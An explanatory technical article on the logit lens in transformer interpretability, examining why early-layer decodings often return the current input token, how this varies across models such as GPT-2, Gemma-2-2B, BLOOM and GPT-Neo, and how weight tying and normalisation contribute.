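# Why logit-lens decodings at shallow transformer layers return the current input token

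## How the logit lens reads a token from an intermediate layer

The logit lens is a method for inspecting the intermediate layers of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers and normally converts only the final layer's output into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an intermediate layer's output, which gives the word the network would predict if that layer were the last. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the method in *interpreting GPT*, using OpenAI's model GPT-2. It is now a routine tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs.

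Language models are trained to predict the next token, but in the early layers of many models the logit lens returns the token the model has just read. This self-echo looks like a mistake, and GPT-2 hardly shows it. Explaining the difference between models requires knowing which vector the lens reads and what the lens leaves out.

### One token's way through the network

A model first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). This section uses the sentence "Water boils at one hundred degrees" and, for simplicity, treats each word as one token.

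The largest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and stores a vector of 1,600 numbers for each one as a row of the embedding matrix W_E. For the token "boils", the model looks up the corresponding row and adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum, the embedding e, then passes through 48 blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which collects information only from the current and earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each of these computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the existing one.

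Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one position after a given layer is the hidden state. If u_k stands for everything that block k adds, attention and MLP together, then the hidden state after ℓ blocks is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out in full and which shortens to

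h_ℓ = e + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_ℓ

The embedding is a term in this sum at every depth. Elhage and colleagues stress that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, which a layer can do only by adding the negative of that information.

After the last block, number L, the model turns h_L into a prediction. The final normalisation comes first and brings the vector to a standard size. Many recent models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Next comes the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model scores each token by the dot product of its row with the normalised state, so a token scores high when the state points along its row. These scores are the logits that give the lens its name. The softmax function converts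 them into probabilities that add up to one:

p = softmax( W_U · norm(h_L) )

GPT-2 uses its embedding matrix a second time as the unembedding, an arrangement called weight tying. Other models learn two separate matrices.

Publications number layers differently, and an off-by-one error matters for a phenomenon that occurs in the first few layers. Counting the embedding as layer 0 is convenient because layer ℓ is then the state after ℓ blocks. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, describes the same order, with a list of hidden states that starts with the embedding output and then has one entry per layer. The plots in *interpreting GPT* number the block outputs from 0 to 47 and treat the embedding separately, so their row 0 is layer 1 in this numbering.

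### What the lens leaves out

Seen from layer ℓ, the final state is the present state plus everything that the remaining blocks will add:

h_L = h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1) + … + u_L

The logit lens, in the description of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, sets all of those later additions to zero. What remains is

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(h_ℓ) )

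The token with the highest probability is the readout. The method needs no training and no parameters beyond those of the model.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose that vectors have two coordinates, the model has two blocks, and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "boils" and (0, 1) for "at". At the position of "boils", the state starts as e = (2, 0). Block 1 adds (0, 1) and block 2 adds (−1, 2). Ignoring normalisation, the lens at layer 0 gives "boils" a score of 2 and "at" a score of 0. At layer 1 the state is (2, 1), so "boils" still leads by 2 to 1. The final state is (1, 3), and the model correctly predicts "at". The lens returns a self-echo at layer 1 because it leaves out block 2's contribution of (−1, 2). Block 1 had already moved the state towards "at", but the top token alone does not show this.

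RMSNorm with all its gains at 1 divides (2, 1) by about 1.58, which keeps the two tokens in the same order but lowers the probability of "boils" from 73% to 65%. Learned gains can also change which token comes first, because they weight the coordinates unequally. Authors differ on whether and how to normalise. Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their formula, whereas *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes it. For GPT-2, nostalgebraist took the states after the normalisation but before its learned coordinate-wise part. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) normalises a vector only if it has not already come out of a normalisation layer, which is sensible because a second pass would apply the gains twice.

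Applying the output matrix to a state from the middle of the network need not produce anything meaningful. nostalgebraist observes that a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 except that each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. Such a model would lose no information, but the lens would return nonsense. The additive design makes this unlikely in practice. A block that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next unless training favors changing them. The lens therefore relies on the assumption, stated in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, that a concept at layer ℓ already lies along the direction it will have at the output.

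That assumption holds only in part. In Pythia 12B, an open research model, Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states differ more the more layers separate them. They also question treating the later blocks' additions as zero. Those additions may have a nonzero average, and if the network has come to depend on that average as a kind of constant, the lens applies the output matrix to a kind of vector that doesn't occur in normal operation. Their tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned map for each layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduce the Jacobian lens, which replaces the remaining layers with the average linear effect that a state has on the final layer, at its own position and later ones. The logit lens is the special case in which that effect is the identity, as if the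 remaining blocks left the vector unchanged. They consider this reasonable in late layers and increasingly poor in earlier ones. The logit lens is therefore least reliable at the depths where the self-echo appears, so early readouts need more care than late ones.

The formula for h_ℓ as a simple sum depends on the architecture. Belrose and colleagues assume the common "pre-LayerNorm" design, in which each block normalises its own input but not the stream itself. The models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widen the residual stream into several parallel streams and mix them through learned matrices from block to block, so the formula no longer holds. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such models.

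### From the token just read to the token to come

A transformer computes a prediction at every position of its input, not just the last. People who know language models from chat windows do not expect this. It was one of the things that confused the thirteen philosophy graduate students at a workshop Lincroft and colleagues ran on the logit lens.

During training, the model learns to predict the next token at every position in parallel. The six tokens of "Water boils at one hundred degrees" provide five training examples, such as predicting "boils" from "Water" and "at" from "Water boils". The model can process all five together because attention cannot look ahead, so no position has access to the token it must predict. As a result, the hidden state at position i starts as the embedding of token i but is trained to predict token i+1. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) describe this as a systematic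 offset of one token in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the state at the first layer holds hardly any information beyond which token the model has just read, while the final state yields the next-token prediction directly. If the lens returns the current token at layer 0, its output must therefore change at some later layer, unless the next token is the same as the current one. At the first "very" in "very very good", for example, returning the current token is also a correct prediction. nostalgebraist pointed out that GPT must finish this change by the last layer, so the more layers at which the state still looks like token i, the fewer remain for turning it into token i+1.

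Researchers usually lay out lens readouts in a grid of layers and positions. The grid below shows invented readouts for an imaginary 12-block model. The column headings are the input tokens, and each cell holds the lens's top token.

| Layer | Water | boils | at | one | hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Water | boils | at | one | hundred |
| 3 | Water | boils | at | one | hundred |
| 6 | Water | ItemStyle | itself | #### | hundreds |
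| 9 | vapor | at | temperatures | hundred | percent |
| 12 | is | at | 100 | hundred | degrees |

Every cell at layers 0 and 3 is a self-echo. At layer 6, "Water" still decodes to itself, but "ItemStyle" under "boils" is an uninterpretable readout because it is neither the current token nor a sensible continuation of "Water boils". The cells at layers 9 and 12 are next-token guesses, which count as guesses even when they are wrong. For example, "percent" is a fair continuation of "one hundred", and at layer 12 the imaginary model predicts "100" where the sentence has "one". Some cells are hard to classify. "Hundreds" under "hundred", for instance, is a near echo that a count of exact matches would miss.

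Real grids are messier but contain the same kinds of cell. Lys and colleagues decoded the states of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on a Wikipedia article about the Fourier transform. Up to layer 6, most positions returned their own token. In the middle of the network, many returned unrelated tokens such as "AddTagHelper", "lenker" and "ReusableCell". From layer 21 on, the position of "chord" returned "into", the next word in the article, and the position of "musical" returned "instrument", although the next word was "chord". The change came at different depths for different positions. The position of "musical" kept returning its own token up to layer 20, while the position of "into" alternated between its own token and a start-of-text marker within the first seven layers.

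A readout can also fall outside these kinds. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Both are associations that the model has added at that position, rather than the word just read or a word that would directly follow "Tower" in the sentence.

Nostalgebraist wrote of what GPT "believes" after each step, but put the word in quotation marks and added that the lens extracts only some of the information in the states. Belrose and colleagues argue against reading a column of such a grid literally as a sequence of beliefs. A rational agent's beliefs should not change in a direction that an onlooker can predict, since the agent could have made the correction already. Logit-lens readouts do change predictably, because the lens is biased towards certain vocabulary items at nearly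 every depth. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the researchers found a gap of 4 to 5 bits at most layers between the average readout and the model's average final output. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

A readout shows only that the normalised state has a larger dot product with one row of W_U than with any other. Training optimises only the final state for that comparison, which is why *The Latin Substrate* (2026) cautions that early readouts can be poorly calibrated. Reading "boils" at layer 3 of the illustration is therefore not evidence that the model is predicting "boils" as the next token. It also doesn't prove that later layers use the word's identity, since decoded tokens show at most what one could recover from a state, as Barez and colleagues write.

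The number of layers at which the logit lens returns the input token varies a great deal between models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the resemblance to the input was mostly gone after the first block, having expected a gradual shift from resembling the input in early layers to resembling the output in late ones.

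## Which models return the current token, and for how many layers

The logit lens returns the current input token for more than half the layers in OPT-125M and BLOOM, for about the first quarter of Gemma-2-2B, and for less than one block in GPT-2. The evidence is uneven because researchers used different measures for different models, and only Gemma-2-2B among the five models below has a match rate averaged over many texts.

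| Model | Blocks | Top readout in the early layers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | Often the current token, in more than half the layers | Example text (Belrose and colleagues) |
| BLOOM 560M | 24 | Often the current token, in more than half the layers | Example text (Belrose and colleagues) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | The current token at most positions up to layer 6, and at one position up to layer 20 | Seven positions of one article, plus a top-5 test on 1,000 sequences (Lys and colleagues) |
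| GPT-2, largest version | 48 | Almost never the current token after block 1 | A few passages (*interpreting GPT*) |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 32 | Mostly uninterpretable before layer 21 | Example text (Belrose and colleagues) |

### Gemma-2-2B

In the Fourier-transform example from Lys and colleagues, the seven tokens "musical chord into the intensities of its" stop returning themselves at different depths. Up to layer 6, every position returns its own token in at least some layers, though "into", "intensities" and "of" alternate with another readout. At layers 7 to 9, four of the seven positions still return their own token. At layer 10, only "musical" and "the" do, while "chord" returns "chords". From layer 11 to layer 20, only "musical" still returns itself.

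A position can stop returning the current token several layers before it starts returning the next one. The position of "chord" last returns "chord" at layer 9 and first returns the next word, "into", at layer 18. For most of the layers in between, it returns "itself". At "musical", by contrast, the decoding changes directly from "musical" to "instrument".

Seven positions are too few to establish a rate, so Lys and colleagues also tested 1,000 randomly sampled sequences from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They decoded the hidden states at each layer and checked whether the five highest-scoring tokens included the current token, and whether they included the next one. The current token appeared more often in the early layers, and the next token more often in the late ones. They place the transition at around layer 17, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Because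 it came so late, they tried training models with weakened residual connections.

The logit lens can stop returning the current token before a transition at layer 17. In the Fourier example, it had stopped doing so at six of the seven positions by layer 11. The transition is the layer at which one of two particular tokens overtakes the other, and a third token may rank first in many of the layers before it. The test also compares the late readouts with the word that follows in the article, not with the model's final prediction, so the next-token match rate can stay low even after the model has settled on a prediction. For example, "instrument" is a sensible guess after "musical", but it counts as a miss because the article continues with "chord".

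### Cosine measures for Llama and Mistral

A top-5 test counts a token as a match if it ranks fifth but not if it ranks sixth. To avoid depending on that cut-off, Lys and colleagues added two continuous measures and applied them to Gemma-2-2B and two other open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

One measure is the cosine similarity between the hidden state and a token's embedding. It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The researchers computed it for the current token and for the next token. The other measure locates the state along the line that joins those two embeddings. If a is the embedding of the current token, b that of the next token and h the hidden state, the position along the line is

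t = (h − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

This gives 0 at the current token and 1 at the next token. In all three models, the states move from the current token towards the next token as depth increases, but the transition comes at a different depth in each. The paper shows the curves for Llama and Mistral but doesn't give a transition layer for either.

The projection can rise smoothly from 0 to 1 even when the state resembles neither token for a long middle stretch, like the one in the Fourier example. If a and b have the same length, a state perpendicular to both has t = 0.5, the same value as a state halfway between them.

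Whether closeness to an embedding amounts to a self-echo depends on which matrix the embedding comes from, because the logit lens compares the state with the rows of W_U. Lys and colleagues write only of "embeddings", and they introduce their method for models that use one matrix for both input and output. The wording makes no difference for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, which use a single matrix, but it matters for Mistral-7B-v0.3, which has two.

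Suppose a token's row is (1, 0) in W_E and (0, 1) in W_U. At layer 0 the state is (1, 0), so its cosine similarity to the token's input embedding is 1, but the logit lens gives the token a score of 0. If the Mistral curves use W_E, they start at a perfect match because the state at layer 0 is the input embedding, regardless of what the lens would return.

Input and output matrices differ in real models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that a shared matrix resembles the output matrices of comparable models with separate matrices more than their input embeddings. The Mistral result is therefore good evidence that the state moves away from its starting point, but not that the logit lens returns the current token.

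### BLOOM and OPT-125M

Of the models reported so far, BLOOM, a family of multilingual open models, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, return the current token for the largest share of their layers. Belrose and colleagues found that both do so for more than half of their layers, which means at least seven of the 12 in OPT-125M.

The evidence from Belrose and colleagues is a grid of readouts for an example text in each model. The BLOOM grid comes from the 560-million-parameter version, one of the smallest in a family that goes up to 176 billion, so it doesn't show how the larger versions behave. They say the current token is "often" the top prediction, but they don't say at what share of positions this happens.

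The grids show probabilities, which a list of top tokens would not. In BLOOM 560M, the lens gives the current token a very high probability at many layers and positions, so it leads the other tokens there by a wide margin.

Belrose and colleagues present these grids as failures of the logit lens, because they wanted to see how the model's prediction of the next token develops across layers. A decoding that puts nearly all the probability on the current token is misleading for that purpose, since that token will rarely come next.

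### GPT-2

*interpreting GPT* reports that GPT-2's early layers "almost never look like the input". Its main example runs the largest GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Some early readouts are nonsense, such as "Garland", but many are rough guesses at the next token. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first gives "oreceptor", completing "autoreceptor", and later the correct "oregressive".

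To compare whole probability distributions instead of just their top tokens, nostalgebraist used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the vocabulary, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. It becomes large if Q gives very little probability to tokens that are likely under P.

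The first set of plots shows KL(final ‖ layer), the divergence of each layer's readout from the model's final output. This divergence drops abruptly after the first block and then declines smoothly. nostalgebraist concluded that the first block alone had turned the input into something closer to the final output, 47 blocks later, than to the input.

That conclusion is stronger than the plots support. As a reader called Gurkenglas pointed out, KL divergence is not a distance. It changes when P and Q are swapped, and divergences along a path do not add up as lengths do. nostalgebraist accepted the point in an addendum and called the original picture of a jump followed by smooth convergence misleading.

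The drop in divergence after the first block calls for caution, because a block that merely erased the current token, without predicting anything, would also produce a large drop. At layer 0 the readout puts almost all its probability on the current token and almost none on the likely next tokens, so it diverges greatly from the final output. Values in this set of plots went far above 30, where nostalgebraist cut off the colour scale. A readout that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 with natural logarithms, or 15.6 in bits.

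The addendum reverses the comparison and plots KL(input ‖ layer). Because the input readout has nearly all its probability on one token, this is close to −log q, where q is the probability that the layer's readout gives to the current token. After the first block, the current token is no longer the top prediction and this divergence also jumps, but by far less, and it never reaches 30.

Even at layers where the current token is not the top prediction, it often ranks well above chance. A rank of 1 would mean that the logit lens returns the current token. In many cases nostalgebraist found ranks in the hundreds or thousands, but not the tens of thousands. A token placed at random would have an average rank of about 25,000, while rank 1,000 is within the top 2% of the vocabulary.

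Ranks vary widely between positions. Three commas in the same passage change rank very differently across the layers, so a token's identity alone does not determine how visible it stays. nostalgebraist suspected that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens, such as "plasma" in another example, but noted that "G" and "PT" fade quickly even at the first mention of GPT in the passage.

### GPT-Neo

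GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, fits neither pattern. Belrose and colleagues show a grid of logit-lens predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B on an excerpt from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, and none of the predictions before layer 21 are interpretable.

This poor result came from a version of the lens that nostalgebraist had designed in 2021 specifically to make GPT-Neo readable. Instead of leaving out all the remaining blocks, it passes the intermediate state through the last one before decoding:

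LogitLens_ext(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ)) )

Here F_L(h_ℓ) is what the last block would add if it received h_ℓ as input. Belrose and colleagues describe the extension as only partially successful.

A count of early readouts that return the current token would be low for both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Many of GPT-2's early readouts are already plausible continuations, while most of GPT-Neo's are neither continuations nor the current token. A low count therefore shows only that the states do not point mainly along the current token's row of W_U. The model may not have started predicting the next token, and it may still retain information about the current one.

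### What each measure can miss

Whether a hidden state counts as an echo can depend on the measure. Suppose the lens gives these invented probabilities at some layer for the position of "boils" in "Water boils at one hundred degrees": "itself" 12%, "various" 9%, "boils" 8%, "boiling" 7% and "at" 5%.

- **Top-1** finds no echo, because "itself" comes first.
- **Top-5** finds a match with the current token and also with the next token.
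- **Rank** puts the current token third out of tens of thousands.
- **KL divergence** from a readout that has all its probability on "boils" is −log 0.08, or about 2.5.
- **Cosine similarity**, computed only for "boils" and "at", cannot reveal that "itself" scores higher than both.

Top-1 is the strictest measure and the easiest to interpret, but it ignores every token below first place. It would miss the "boils" in this example, and it also misses variants such as "chords" for "chord". It counts a first-place token with 8% probability the same as one with 99%, so it cannot separate cases where BLOOM returns the current token with high probability from marginal ones.

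Counting a match when the current token is anywhere in the top five includes near misses, but it also adds false matches. The logit lens favours certain vocabulary items regardless of the text, and if one of them is a common word such as "the", it will match every position where "the" is the current token. A useful control would check how often the top five tokens include the current token of another, randomly chosen position. Lys and colleagues do not report such a control, so some of their matches may come from this bias.

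Rank can show a weak trace of the current token, as in GPT-2, but it doesn't measure the differences between scores. A token at rank 500 may score almost the same as the token at rank 50, or far lower. Frequent words may also rank high at every position.

KL divergence compares whole distributions, so it depends on how confident a readout is as well as which tokens it ranks highly. When a readout goes from 99% on one token to an even spread over the vocabulary, its divergence from almost any final output falls, even though it contains no more information about the next token.

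Cosine similarity needs no cut-off and can be computed without converting anything to probabilities. However, it ignores vector length, whereas the lens uses dot products, so a token with a longer row in W_U can get a higher logit despite a smaller cosine. It also ignores the learned gains of the final normalisation. If all the embeddings share a large common component, a state can have a high cosine with every token.

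Lincroft and colleagues describe the usual logit-lens grid, in which each cell shows the top token and uses colour to show one number, such as its probability or rank. This format makes it easy to see where the current token ranks first, but not where it ranks second or third. They also warn that information the model uses later may not appear among the top-ranked tokens, so no measure based on those tokens can establish that the current token is no longer represented.

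GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B differ even when compared by the same measure. In published top-1 grids, the current token disappears after one block of GPT-2 but persists at most positions through six blocks of Gemma-2-2B. A top-5 test would probably not change the result for GPT-2, because its current tokens often rank in the hundreds or worse. It is unclear how typical the chosen passages are.

### Models released in 2025 and 2026

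Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 all date from 2024. There appear to be no published logit-lens echo rates for newer models, although several recent works examine early layers in other ways.

Some of this research measures when the model's final prediction appears rather than how many layers return the input token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses the tuned lens to find the layer after which the final prediction stays among the top-ranked tokens. That layer can be far from the last one that returns the input token. In the Gemma example, eight layers separate the last layer that returns "chord" from the first that returns "into".

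*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) comes closer to counting how often each layer returns the current token. For each position and layer, it finds the token whose embedding has the smallest cosine distance to the hidden state. This method compares the state with the whole vocabulary, unlike the cosines for Llama and Mistral. From about layer 8, the states become harder to match to any particular embedding. Because the method uses embeddings instead of the output matrix, its results apply to the logit lens only where the two matrices are the same.

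*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the early logit-lens readouts from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as noise. On a question about the colour of a planet, the lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. However, the paper's comparison of readouts starts in what it calls the early middle of the network, so it does not show whether the first few layers return the current token.

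The same paper reports that the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens almost never agree on the top token in layers 0 to 33. The researchers take this as a sign that none of the three gives meaningful readouts there. But the disagreement alone doesn't show that the logit lens readouts are meaningless, because the logit lens and the tuned lens would also disagree almost everywhere if the first returned the current token and the second predicted the next one.

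Another experiment in that paper uses the Jacobian lens to test something close to a self-echo. The researchers placed country names in 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", and tracked each name's rank at its own position. The name did not rank highly in the very early layers, but it began to appear among the top readouts after a few layers. The state at the start of the network contains little besides the current token's identity, so the low initial rank must result from how the Jacobian lens decodes the state, not from a lack of information in it.

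*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports this interpretation with tests on recent open models, including Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The R-lens is a Jacobian lens that changes how each state's effect on the final layer is calculated, to try to stop errors from building up over many blocks. In early layers, where the ordinary Jacobian lens often returns unrelated fragments, the R-lens tends to return the current token or something similar. For example, it returns a Chinese word meaning "of color" at the token "color" and "fifth" at "fourth", neither of which would be counted as an exact match.

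The Jacobian lens and the R-lens can also return the current token, but for a different reason than the logit lens. Both estimate which words a state makes more likely at its own position and at later ones, and a word that has just appeared may well appear again. At similar depths, the R-lens also returns words related to the current token. At "sushi" it returns "Japan" by layer 2, and at "Jordan", in a sentence about the athlete Michael Jordan, it returns "basketball" by layer 4.

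## Why a token's own embedding decodes to that token

At layer 0, before the first block, the hidden state is the current token's embedding. If the model uses the same matrix for input and output, the logit lens takes the dot product of this embedding with every row of that matrix, including the embedding itself. A vector usually has a larger dot product with itself than with other vectors, so the readout is usually the current token. This argument doesn't apply to models with separate input and output matrices, and measurements of several such models give little reason to expect the current token at layer 0.

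### When a token outscores every other token

Let e_v be the row of the shared matrix for token v, and leave normalisation and position aside for now. When the model reads v, the lens gives each token u the score e_u · e_v. The score of v itself is e_v · e_v = |e_v|², the squared length of its vector. The lens therefore returns v exactly when

|e_v|² > e_u · e_v for every other token u

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with the vectors cat = (2, 0), sat = (0, 2) and mat = (1, 1). For the input "cat", the dot-product scores are 4 for "cat", 0 for "sat" and 2 for "mat", so "cat" decodes to itself. If we add a fourth token with a longer vector, the = (3, 1), then "cat" decodes to "the", which scores 6.

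| Token read | Score of "cat" | Score of "sat" | Score of "mat" | Score of "the" | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | the |
| sat | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | sat |
| mat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | the |
| the | 6 | 2 | 4 | 10 | the |

A dot product equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Dividing the condition by |e_v| therefore gives

|e_v| > |e_u| · cos(e_u, e_v)

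If all tokens had different vectors of the same length, every token would decode to itself. The token with the longest vector always does. A token fails to decode to itself only if some other vector is longer and points in a similar enough direction. For example, the vector for "the" has length 3.16, the vector for "cat" has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.95, so decoding the vector for "cat" gives "the" a higher score than "cat". If the cosine were 0.5, the vector for "the" would have to be more than twice as long as the vector for "cat" to score higher.

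GPT-2 also adds a position vector p to the token's row, which adds e_u · p to the score of every token u. This term depends on the position but not on the current token, so it can favour the wrong token. Many newer models encode position inside their attention layers instead, so their state at layer 0 is the token's row alone.

### What normalisation changes

As in the earlier example with "boils", RMSNorm with all gains at 1 changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. Some models multiply all embeddings by a constant at the input, which cannot change the ranking at layer 0 either.

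Learned gains can change the ranking of tokens. Without them, "the" decodes to itself by a wide margin in the four-token vocabulary. RMSNorm turns its vector (3, 1) into (1.34, 0.45), and a gain of 0.1 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second turns that into (0.13, 0.45). "Sat" then scores 0.89 and "the" only 0.85. As long as all gains are positive, the original condition still holds after multiplying each coordinate of every embedding by the square root of its gain. This leaves "sat" with a length of 2 but shortens "the" from 3.16 to 1.38.

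GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the coordinates' average from each coordinate. This turns both "cat" (2, 0) and "the" (3, 1) into (1, −1), so the two tokens tie and no decoder could tell them apart. The example exaggerates the effect because it has only two dimensions, while in the largest GPT-2 the subtraction removes one direction out of 1,600.

### GPT-2 and GPT-Neo at layer 0

Nearly every token in GPT-2's vocabulary decodes to itself. Calvin University's course notebook *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* applies the output matrix of a model with this vocabulary to the embedding of "her". The highest-scoring tokens are "her", "hers" and "herself", in that order. According to the notebook, a token's best match is almost always itself, though the embeddings differ in length. In the smallest GPT-2, the exceptions include some words with a leading space, which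 decode to the version without the space because its vector is longer.

Arora reported in an Alignment Forum comment that multiplying GPT-2's embeddings by its output matrix returns the input token almost perfectly. The same test on GPT-Neo, which also ties its weights, always returned the token with the longest vector.

The cause is a large component that all of GPT-Neo's embeddings share. In the 125-million-parameter version, the average embedding has a length of about 11.4, and the mean of all the embeddings, m, has a length of about 11. If d_u is what distinguishes token u from the mean, then e_u = m + d_u, and the score of u after v is

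e_u · e_v = (|m|² + m · d_v) + m · d_u + d_u · d_v

The bracketed part is the same for every u, so it does not affect the ranking. The next term, m · d_u, does not depend on the current token v. If m is long enough, this term outweighs d_u · d_v, and the same token ranks first whatever v is. Arora's test omits the final normalisation, which could shrink the shared component, so a full logit lens might do better. Still, such a component may partly explain why the early readouts of GPT-Neo-2.7B are uninterpretable.

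Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured how similar token embeddings are to one another in dozens of open models, using a threshold two standard deviations above the average cosine between two tokens. For Gemma-2-2B the threshold is 0.35, so a token at the threshold would need a vector about 2.9 times as long as the current token's to outscore it. For Gemma 7B, an older tied model, the threshold is 0.999, so a slightly longer vector would be enough. Guha calls this model an extreme outlier and does not investigate the cause.

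Most pairs of tokens fall below the threshold, but the pairs in which one token is most likely to decode to the other lie above it. According to Guha, many of the most similar pairs are variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". So when a token doesn't decode to itself, it may decode to a variant of the same word.

### Where weight tying comes from

Weight tying is older than the transformer, and an early objection to it concerned this self-score. The word2vec method of 2013 learns word vectors by predicting which words occur near each other, directly from the dot products of their vectors. *word2vec Explained* (2014) assumes that each word has one vector as a word and a different one as context. It explains in a footnote that "dog" rarely occurs near another "dog", so the pair should get a low score. If a single vector v served both roles, the score would be v · v, which the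 paper says cannot be low.

The dot product v · v of a token's embedding v with itself can be low if v is short, so training that lowers v · v would push the vectors towards zero, as Press and Wolf (2016) point out in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*. When they tied word2vec's two matrices anyway, the vectors' correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.66 to 0.50 on one benchmark.

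Tying helped in recurrent networks, the standard language models of the time. It reduced a large network from 66 to 51 million parameters and improved its perplexity on test data from 78.4 to 74.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words to which the model has narrowed its prediction, so lower is better. Mnih and Hinton had already shared one matrix in a 2009 model but, as Press and Wolf note, did not explain the choice or test its effect.

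Press and Wolf argue that the objection from word2vec does not apply to these networks because they have layers between input and output, as transformers also do. At the position of "dog", the final state must give "dog" a low score, since words seldom occur twice in a row. The blocks can lower that score however high it was at layer 0. Training compares only the final state with the output rows, so it puts no direct pressure on the layer-0 score. A tied model can therefore predict well even though its embeddings decode to the current token.

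### Which models tie their weights

Today, tying is most common in small models, where it saves the largest share of parameters. The embedding and unembedding matrices together hold 73% of the parameters in Pythia-70M but only 9% in Pythia-2.8B, according to Lopardo and colleagues. Lys and colleagues note that tying is uncommon in models with more than 70 billion parameters.

The table combines information from Lopardo and colleagues, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), and *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025).

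| Family | One shared matrix | Two separate matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | 8B and larger |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 8B and 70B |
| Gemma | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma 3 | |
| SmolLM2 | All sizes | |
| OLMo | OLMo-1B of February 2024 | OLMo-1B of July 2024, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| DeepSeek | | DeepSeek-V3 |
| EleutherAI's models | GPT-Neo-2.7B | All Pythia models |

Findings about one model size may therefore not hold for another size in the same family. For example, if the logit lens returns the input token at layer 0 of Qwen3-4B, that is no evidence that it does so in Qwen3-32B.

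### Models with two matrices

If a model learns its unembedding separately, let w_u be the row of W_U for token u. The current token v is the readout at layer 0 only if

w_v · e_v > w_u · e_v for every other token u

The left side is no longer a squared length, so it can be zero or negative. Nothing in the architecture makes w_v and e_v point the same way.

Separate embedding and unembedding matrices also let a model score the two orders of a token pair differently, so at layer 0 an untied model could in principle return a guess at the next token instead of the current one. With one shared matrix and no normalisation, "York" after "New" gets the same score as "New" after "York", because e_u · e_v = e_v · e_u, even though the first order is common and the second is rare.

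Lopardo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each token's input row and its output row in two untied models. The average was 0.012 in the July 2024 OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. Guha likewise found that a token's two rows are largely orthogonal in several untied models.

An average cosine near zero rules out an echo only if some other tokens score higher. Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 dimensions, and the cosine between two random vectors with that many dimensions is typically about 0.02 in either direction. Among 50,000 random vectors, the best match would reach about 0.08. If the rows behave roughly like random vectors of similar length, a token with a cosine of −0.001 would rank near the middle of the vocabulary. This is an estimate, not a measured echo rate. Individual tokens may still decode to themselves despite the average, and the cosines do not include the learned gains.

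*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* compares models of different sizes by checking whether the same pairs of tokens are close together in each. Among the untied Llama 3 models, the unembedding matrices agree strongly but the embedding matrices do not. This is indirect evidence that the two matrices in each of these models arrange the vocabulary differently.

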